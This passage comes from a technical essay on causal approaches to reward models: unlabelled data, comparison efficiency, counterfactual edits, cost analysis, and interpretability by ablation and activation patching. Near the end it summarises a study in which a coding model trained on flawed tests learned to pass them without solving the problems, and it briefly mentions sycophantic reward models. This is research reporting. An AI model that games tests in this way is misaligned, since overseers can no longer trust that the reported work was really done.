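| Semi-supervised learning | 0.04 (55 results) | 1.70 (50 results) |
| Domain adaptation | 5.18 (22 results) | 1.26 (11 results) |

Both differences go the predicted way and are statistically significant. However, the tasks in the two columns differ in much more than causal direction, and Jin and colleagues acknowledge possible selection bias. The adaptation result is also ambiguous, because if the mechanism had stayed the same, the old model might have needed little adapting.

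They also ran a controlled experiment with English text and a simple cipher, adding random noise to whichever text served as the effect. Unlabelled data improved translation scores by 2 to 4 points in the causal direction and by 38 in the anti-causal one. Part of that gap may come from the experiment's design. The extra training taught the model to remove noise, which it must do to recover the clean text in the anti-causal direction, but no training can teach it to predict the random noise in the causal direction.

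Reward models normally start from a language model pre-trained on vast amounts of unlabelled text, and they depend on what it learned. This conflicts with a strict reading of the principle, which implies that unlabelled text can't help a reward model because the answer exists before the rating. Human judgements concern the meaning of a text, so the mechanism that produces the text and the one that produces the rating share a good deal of information. Jin and colleagues' advice to record which part of each example came first takes almost no effort and is still worth following. But a developer should test whether extra unlabelled data help, not infer it from the causal direction.

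### More information from each comparison

A comparison teaches a model less when the features it should separate are correlated. Let a rater's preference depend linearly on the gaps between two answers in two features, each gap having variance 1, with correlation r between them. Only the part of one gap that the other can't predict helps to separate their effects, and that part has variance 1 − r². With n comparisons and noise variance s²,

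variance of an estimated effect ≈ s² / (n · (1 − r²))

When features have correlation r, a lab needs 1/(1 − r²) times as many comparisons to reach the same precision as with uncorrelated features. The factor is about 1.6 at r = 0.6, 5.3 at r = 0.9 and 50 at r = 0.99. At r = 1, latent overlap fails and no number of comparisons is enough. These factors are approximate because the Bradley–Terry model isn't linear. They apply only to separating the features' effects, which isn't necessary for predicting choices on similar data.

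A lab can reduce the factor by choosing its comparisons. If raters like either length or completeness and the lab doesn't know which, only pairs in which one answer is longer and the other is more complete are informative, as with truthfulness and instruction-following in UltraFeedback. If the two hypotheses start out equally likely and raters choose according to their true preference 75% of the time, one such comparison provides about 0.19 bits of information, out of a possible 1. But choosing comparisons by expected information only helps with hypotheses somebody has thought of, and the lab has to update its model between rounds.

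Asking raters for reasons is another option. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* with a method called ReCouPLe, using trajectories of simulated robot arms rather than language models. In each comparison, the preferable arm was the one that handled the larger of two cubes. The larger cube was always red in the picking task and always blue in the placing task, so a reward model could learn colour instead of size.

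ReCouPLe turns each trajectory and each reason, such as "the cube is larger", into vectors. It splits the trajectory's vector into one part along the reason's vector and another at right angles to it. Training makes the first part explain the preference, and a stricter version also penalises any difference in reward that comes from the second part. Hwang and colleagues then swapped the colours and measured how often the stricter version and an ordinary model picked the right trajectory.

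| Comparisons per task | 200 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking, no reasons | 57.3% | 62.7% | 60.0% | 69.3% |
| Picking, ReCouPLe | 73.3% | 82.0% | 82.0% | 91.3% |
| Placing, no reasons | 66.7% | 76.0% | 82.0% | 76.7% |
| Placing, ReCouPLe | 74.7% | 84.7% | 94.0% | 92.0% |

In the picking task, 200 comparisons with reasons beat 2,000 without, so collecting reasons would be worthwhile even if it made each comparison cost ten times as much. In the placing task, 200 with reasons did slightly worse than 500 without, so at that scale reasons would be worthwhile only if they made each comparison cost less than 2.5 times as much. The lab may not need a reason for every comparison, since accuracy was 78.3% for picking and 94.0% for placing when only a quarter of 1,000 comparisons had reasons.

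The reasons were synthetic, always correct and, in this experiment, all about size, whereas real raters give varied and sometimes mistaken reasons. Still, a simpler method given the same reasons reached only 76.0% on picking with 2,000 comparisons, so the way ReCouPLe uses the reasons also matters. The rater explanations in Community Alignment would be good data for testing the idea on language models.

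### Editing examples by hand

In text classification, researchers have tried to get more from each example by having people edit it just enough to change the label. If a caption says that two children are eating pizza, "the children are eating" follows from it. Change "eating" to "drinking" and it no longer does. The hope is that a model trained on both versions will learn which words matter. (The rewritten pairs for reward models apply a similar idea to preferences.)

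Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, trained the language model RoBERTa on 8,300 examples (1,700 originals and their edits). On text from other sources, the resulting model did better than one trained on the 1,700 originals alone, but no better than one trained on 8,300 unedited examples. On a test built around misleading negations, it did worse than both. The edited set was also less varied, with about 70% as many distinct four-word sequences as the unedited set.

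Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, explain why edits can reduce accuracy. If editors change only the verbs, the other words appear equally under both labels, so the model learns to ignore numbers and negations that also matter. Models trained only on examples with inserted words scored 67.8% on examples with replaced words, compared with 75.2% for models trained on unedited data. Edits helped on unfamiliar text only when there were fewer than about 2,000 training examples. They also helped less with better pre-training. The older model BERT scored 60.2% with edits and 59.7% without, while RoBERTa scored 70.0% with edits and 73.8% without.

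In *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization*, Feder, Wald and colleagues (2023) had more success by keeping the label and changing the spurious feature. In hospital records, a caregiver's writing style can predict the diagnosis because certain patients see certain caregivers. They estimated how other caregivers would have written each note, using medication and laboratory records to avoid mistaking differences between patients for differences in style. At a hospital outside the training data, this raised precision by more than 7 points and recall by more than 8.

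Rewriting the notes was compared with reweighting, which gives more weight to rare combinations of caregiver and diagnosis. Suppose there are two caregivers and two equally common diagnoses, and a different diagnosis accounts for 90% of each caregiver's notes. After reweighting, 1,000 notes are about as informative as 360 balanced ones. At 99%, they are about as informative as 40. Perfect rewrites would avoid this loss, but imperfect ones add an error that more data won't remove.

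Causal guidance improved accuracy in a second test, on restaurant reviews in which mentioning food had become a spurious predictor of the rating. Accuracy was 64% with ordinary training, 68% with reweighting and 75% with guided rewrites. Asking a language model for more examples without causal guidance lowered it to 62%. Guided rewrites brought no benefit on reviews without the added correlation, where they scored 84% and ordinary training scored 85%.

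### Comparing methods at equal cost

A method can need fewer labels and still cost more. Suppose an ordinary reward model needs 10,000 comparisons at $1 each, for a total of $10,000. A causal method reaches the same accuracy with 5,000 comparisons, but collecting annotators' reasons raises the price of each to $1.60 and rewriting adds $3,000, so the total is $11,000. A full account would also include the cost of checking the rewrites, collecting data from several environments, hiring an expert to draw the causal graph, and running the computation for rewriting and training.

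Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal (2020), in *More Bang for Your Buck*, come closest to the comparison a developer needs. They trained RoBERTa to answer yes-or-no questions about a passage and compared new questions with edited ones as training data at a fixed annotation budget. If an edit costs k times as much as a new question, and each new question comes with three edits, a budget that would pay for b new questions pays for b/(1 + 3k) groups of four. For b = 1,500, this gives 3,000 questions at k = 1/3 and 1,500 at k = 1.

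Edited questions gave better results when k, the cost of an edited question divided by the cost of a new one, was 0.6 or lower, and roughly the same results when k was 1. Khashabi and colleagues estimated k at 0.33, because their edited questions cost $0.20 each and they assumed that a new one would cost $0.60. But Huang and colleagues, like Joshi and He, cite a study which found that editing an example takes about as long as writing one. If that holds here too, the advantage of editing largely disappears.

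The language-model study that compared methods at equal annotation cost tested a 2019 model on yes-or-no questions and left out computing costs, so it can't show whether causal methods make RLHF cheaper. The comparisons of causal and ordinary reward models described earlier can't show this either, because the ordinary models were given no extra budget to match the cost of the rewrites.

A fair test would give both methods the same total budget and let the ordinary method spend its budget on more labels, including some from the new domain. It should cover several budgets, because edits helped most when data were scarce. One-off costs, such as drawing a graph, should be reported separately, because a lab that reuses the graph for ten models spends only a tenth of that cost per model.

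## Testing explanations of a model by intervening on it

Zhang, Bauer and colleagues also expected causal methods to make models easier to interpret. A developer could build a model out of named causal factors, so that its reward for an answer is divided into separate amounts for accuracy and clarity. Or a researcher could change an internal part of a finished model and observe the effect on its output. Most of the recent evidence concerns the second approach, which works even if nobody designed the model to be easy to interpret.

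### From a correlate to a cause

Most reward models end in the same way. The network turns the prompt and response into a list of numbers h, its activations, and a last layer called the reward head computes

r = w · h + b

Suppose h has only two entries, an answer's quality and its length in hundreds of words, and b is zero. For the earlier answers A (quality 1.0, 100 words) and B (quality 0.6, 400 words), a biased model with w = (1, 0.3) gives scores of 1.3 and 1.8, and an unbiased one with w = (1, 0) gives 1.0 and 0.6. A probe, a simple model trained to read a concept off the activations, detects length perfectly in both models. But setting the length entry to zero changes the biased model's scores to 1.0 and 0.6 and leaves the unbiased model's scores the same, which shows that only the biased model uses length.

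Real networks spread a concept over many entries, so researchers look for a direction instead. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, had a language model write wordier versions of correct answers to school mathematics problems. They then took three steps:

1. Find the direction p by subtracting the average activations of the concise answers from those of the wordy ones, and rescale it to length 1.
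2. Delete it from every answer's activations: h′ = h − (p · h)p.
3. Recompute the reward from h′ and compare.

The first step depends on both versions answering the same question correctly. If the wordy answers had also been better, by 1 unit of quality per 300 extra words, p would point along (1, 3). Deleting p from the unbiased model would then lower A's reward by 0.4 and B's by 1.26, and an analyst would wrongly conclude that the model rewards length.

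On a benchmark not used to find p, deletion reduced the correlation between reward and length from 0.61 to 0.07 in an older reward model. In a newer one, Skywork-Llama-8B, the correlation rose slightly, from 0.27 to 0.31. This also fits the explanation, because the model had been penalising wordy correct answers and deletion removed that penalty. Average accuracy over five reward models fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

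Sycophancy was harder to remove. Fein and colleagues took questions that each reward model could answer and added a wrong answer suggested by the user, a test that the planted-phrase experiments did not include. The models favoured the user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. Deleting a direction for agreement could not reduce this without side effects, such as making the models agree less with users who were right.

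### When deletion changes nothing

An unchanged reward is weaker evidence than it looks. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) searched two reward models, GRM and FsfairX, for neurons whose activity correlated with length or with four other features of style, and fixed those neurons at their median values. The share of comparisons won by the longer answer fell from 54.9% to 51.7% in GRM but barely changed in FsfairX, from 63.2% to 63.4%.

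FsfairX still favours longer answers, so we can't conclude that it ignores length. The edit covered about 1,900 of its neurons, compared with 21,500 in GRM, and its other neurons may carry the same information. A language model trained on the edited FsfairX's choices had a higher win rate (51.2%, up from 49.7%), although four of the five measured biases had risen slightly. The gain may be noise, but it was not caused by a weaker preference for the targeted features.

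Backup components can hide an effect completely. Suppose two components both track length, and the reward includes the larger of their two signals. If each signal is 1.2, deleting either component leaves that contribution at 1.2, and only deleting both removes it. An analyst who tests components one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither contributes to the reward.

### Swapping activations between answers

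Ablation removes a component or holds its output constant. Activation patching replaces a component's activations with those from another run. If replacing a component's activations on the preferred answer with those from the rejected answer lowers the reward, the component helped to keep the reward high. Patching in the opposite direction tests whether the component's activations from the preferred answer are enough to raise the rejected answer's reward.

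*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) compares patching with attribution, a method that takes less compute. Each layer adds something to the final h, so the reward splits exactly into one contribution per component. Components with larger contributions did not tend to have larger effects when patched. Across 64 components, the average rank correlation between the two measures was −0.26 in one reward model and −0.03 in another. For one pair of answers, the last block made the largest contribution but had a patching effect close to zero, while the first block had the largest patching effect.

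Nadaf explains this by backup pathways, but they can't explain the result for the last block, because no later block can compensate for it. A component that adds the same large amount to both answers would also show a high contribution and no patching effect. The test used only one pair of answers for each of three qualities, so the exact correlations mean little. The test still shows that attribution can't replace an intervention.

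*Alignment is Localized* applies patching to preference training itself. The 2025 paper runs a base model and its preference-tuned version on the same text, copies one layer's activations from one to the other, and measures the change in

log p(preferred response) − log p(rejected response)

Both models process the same words, so their activations line up position by position, which they don't when a patch comes from a different answer.

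### Causal abstraction

Deletion and patching can show that a part matters, but an explanation also says what the part does. Causal abstraction tests this by comparing the network with a small causal model. For the biased reward model, the small model could be

reward = quality + 0.3 × length

We hypothesise that some part of the activations corresponds to "length" in the small model. To test this, we run the network on A and B, copy that part from B's run into A's, and let the network finish. The small model predicts a reward of 1.0 + 0.3 × 4 = 2.2. If the network's output matches such predictions over many pairs, the small model is a good summary of how the network uses length.

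The relevant part is rarely a neat set of neurons. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, describe a method that learns a change of coordinates W, so that each variable gets its own entries. The copied state is then

ĥ = W⁻¹[(I − D)W h(A) + D W h(B)]

where D selects the entries for length and I is the identity matrix. The method trains W until the network's outputs match the small model's predictions as often as possible, so the match has to hold on new pairs as well. W also has to be simple. Grant and colleagues cite a theoretical result that, under certain assumptions, a flexible enough non-linear map can align any causal model with a network. A perfect match would then say more about the map than about the network.

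### States the model never reaches

Setting length to zero in the two-entry example describes an answer with no words, which the reward model would never have to score. Patching can also produce states that would not occur naturally. Suppose a network's natural states fill a circle of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from the state (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle even though both originals were on it.

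Grant and colleagues found that three common methods, including the one that learns W, produce edited states that differ from natural ones. The difference is harmless if later layers ignore it, but it is a problem if it activates a normally inactive pathway, because the edit may then produce the expected behaviour by a route the model never uses. The researchers reduced these differences by adding a training penalty that keeps edited states close to natural ones, but they call this only a first step.

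Nadaf's largest patching effect, 30 reward units, may be an example. Preferred and rejected answers to such prompts differed by 6.4 units on average, and swapping a component between two answers should hardly change the reward more than swapping the whole answer.

*SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) may be another case. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Switching off ten formatting features in six reward models raised accuracy by 7.3 points when the worse answer was better formatted, and lowered it by 5.1 points when the better answer was. Subtracting the average difference in activations between formatted and plain text at each edited layer instead reduced overall accuracy to between 48% and 60%, not far from chance.

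Sun and colleagues conclude that formatting and content are entangled and that only sparse features can separate them. But they subtracted the same vector from both answers, and in a linear network the subtraction would cancel when the two answers were compared. So the collapse must involve later layers responding non-linearly, perhaps to activations they had never received. Fein and colleagues deleted single directions just before the reward head, with no later layers left to respond, and lost less than a point on average.

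### Matching the claim to the evidence

In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that interpretability researchers should state exactly which causal quantity they are estimating. They apply Pearl's ladder to a model that refuses harmful requests.

| Evidence | Supports | Does not support |
|---|---|---|
| Observation: activations in a layer predict refusal | Refusal can be read from this layer | The layer computes refusal |
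| Intervention: editing the activations changes the refusal rate | This edit changes refusals on the tested prompts | This is the only mechanism, or the edit will work on new jailbreaks |
| Counterfactual: on one prompt where the model complied, a given edit would have made it refuse | The edit would have worked in this run | The edit works on other prompts |

On this view, findings fail to generalise either because the claim belongs on a higher rung than the evidence, or because the evidence is on the right rung but fits several explanations whose predictions differ under new conditions. An edit may change a model's answer to one wording of a question but not to a paraphrase.

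In a pilot audit of 186 claims from 50 papers, about half could be read as stronger than their evidence. The audit sorted claims largely by their verbs, such as "encodes" or "mediates", and some authors may have intended weaker claims than those verbs suggest.

Joshi and colleagues call counterfactual claims largely unverifiable, but that seems too pessimistic for claims about a fully specified edit to a model. Although we can't replay a past event with one detail changed, we can rerun a reward model on the same text with one activation changed and everything else fixed. Counterfactuals about concepts are harder to test. To answer "What if this answer had been less confident?", a researcher must first decide which activations should change and which should stay the same.

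Causal representation learning tries to recover variables for which such questions make sense. Suppose an autoencoder compresses activations into quality and length, and reconstructs the activations perfectly. Another that stores the sum and difference of quality and length would reconstruct them just as well, so we can't use reconstruction error to choose between the two. Sparsity helps but doesn't guarantee a unique answer. Data in which the concepts vary separately helps more, as with latent overlap. With enough such variation, some methods provably recover the variables up to their order and scale.

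On a rival, pragmatic view, researchers should choose a useful task and judge methods by their success at it. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on one task carries over only if it rules out explanations that would fail elsewhere. I think the pragmatic standard is enough for a developer who wants to remove length bias from one reward model, as long as the test includes policy training and unfamiliar prompts. Meeting the causal standard should also make it possible to predict when a fix will break, but Joshi and colleagues leave testing such predictions to future work.

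In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model with reinforcement learning on flawed tests, so the reward came from a program rather than from people. The model learned to pass the tests without solving the problems. They found directions linked to judging correctness, predicting what the tests accept and planning exploits. Deleting all three cut the rate of cheating by 26 percentage points, more than deleting random directions did, and lowered ordinary coding accuracy only from 61% to 59%. It also suppressed some genuine partial solutions and increased outright failures. Beigi and colleagues are therefore careful to claim only that the directions are causally involved, not that they are the only mechanism or that deleting them fixes the problem without side effects.

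### Reward models with named factors

Because these tests are laborious, one could instead build an interpretable model from the start. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest that latent features would allow interpretable reward models. ArmoRM, an existing reward model, scores an answer on 19 named objectives and combines the scores with weights that depend on the prompt.

Such a model shows exactly how its scores produce the reward, but the scores may not measure what they are named after. If an answer wins because padding raised its "correctness" score, then "this answer won because it was more correct" is a false explanation, even though the reward was calculated correctly from the scores. Each score therefore needs its own test. For correctness, the test is to change how correct an answer is, by rewriting the text or by patching, and check that the correctness score changes while the others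 mostly don't.

Nadaf's results weakly support ArmoRM. The components that contributed most to its reward varied more across helpfulness, safety and correctness comparisons than they did in Skywork, which produces a single score. But this evidence comes from attribution, which failed to predict the effects of patching.

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, attach names to an ordinary reward model after training. They train one coordinate to follow each attribute, such as length or confidence, using natural differences between answers and controlled rewrites. They then find the direction C in which the activations vary with that coordinate and edit the reward head:

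w′ = w − λ · [(w · C) / (C · C)] · C

With λ = 1, movement along C no longer changes the reward. Across five reward models, combining several such edits raised average accuracy from 52.5% to 60.8% on comparisons where style favours the worse answer. A model that had started to penalise good style would also improve on these comparisons, so a developer should also check comparisons where style favours the better answer. The names describe what the edits remove, but they don't explain the rest of the reward.

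In the mathematics ablation in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, separating the two vectors reduced the variation in reward across answer lengths from 0.14 to 0.03. This does not make the reward readable either, because the entries of the "causal" vector are not labelled with what they represent.

The accuracy lost by using only named factors depends on what those factors leave out. Suppose the differences in true reward between answers are normally distributed and the named factors account for 80% of their variance. A model limited to those factors can pick the better answer at most 85% of the time. If the factors account for 95% of the variance, the maximum is 93%. Leaving out spurious factors can also help. In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, a model trained only on the content factors had much better worst-case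 accuracy than one that also used the spurious ones.

ArmoRM shows that a reward model with named objectives can still be accurate. It solved 94.2% of a small diagnostic set, and Skywork solved 93.5%. The two models had different training data, so isolating the effect of the names would require training both designs on the same comparisons. A developer could also add one unnamed factor to capture whatever the named ones miss, and report how much it contributes to each decision. If the unnamed factor decides most of the close comparisons, the named factors explain little about the cases where an explanation matters most.
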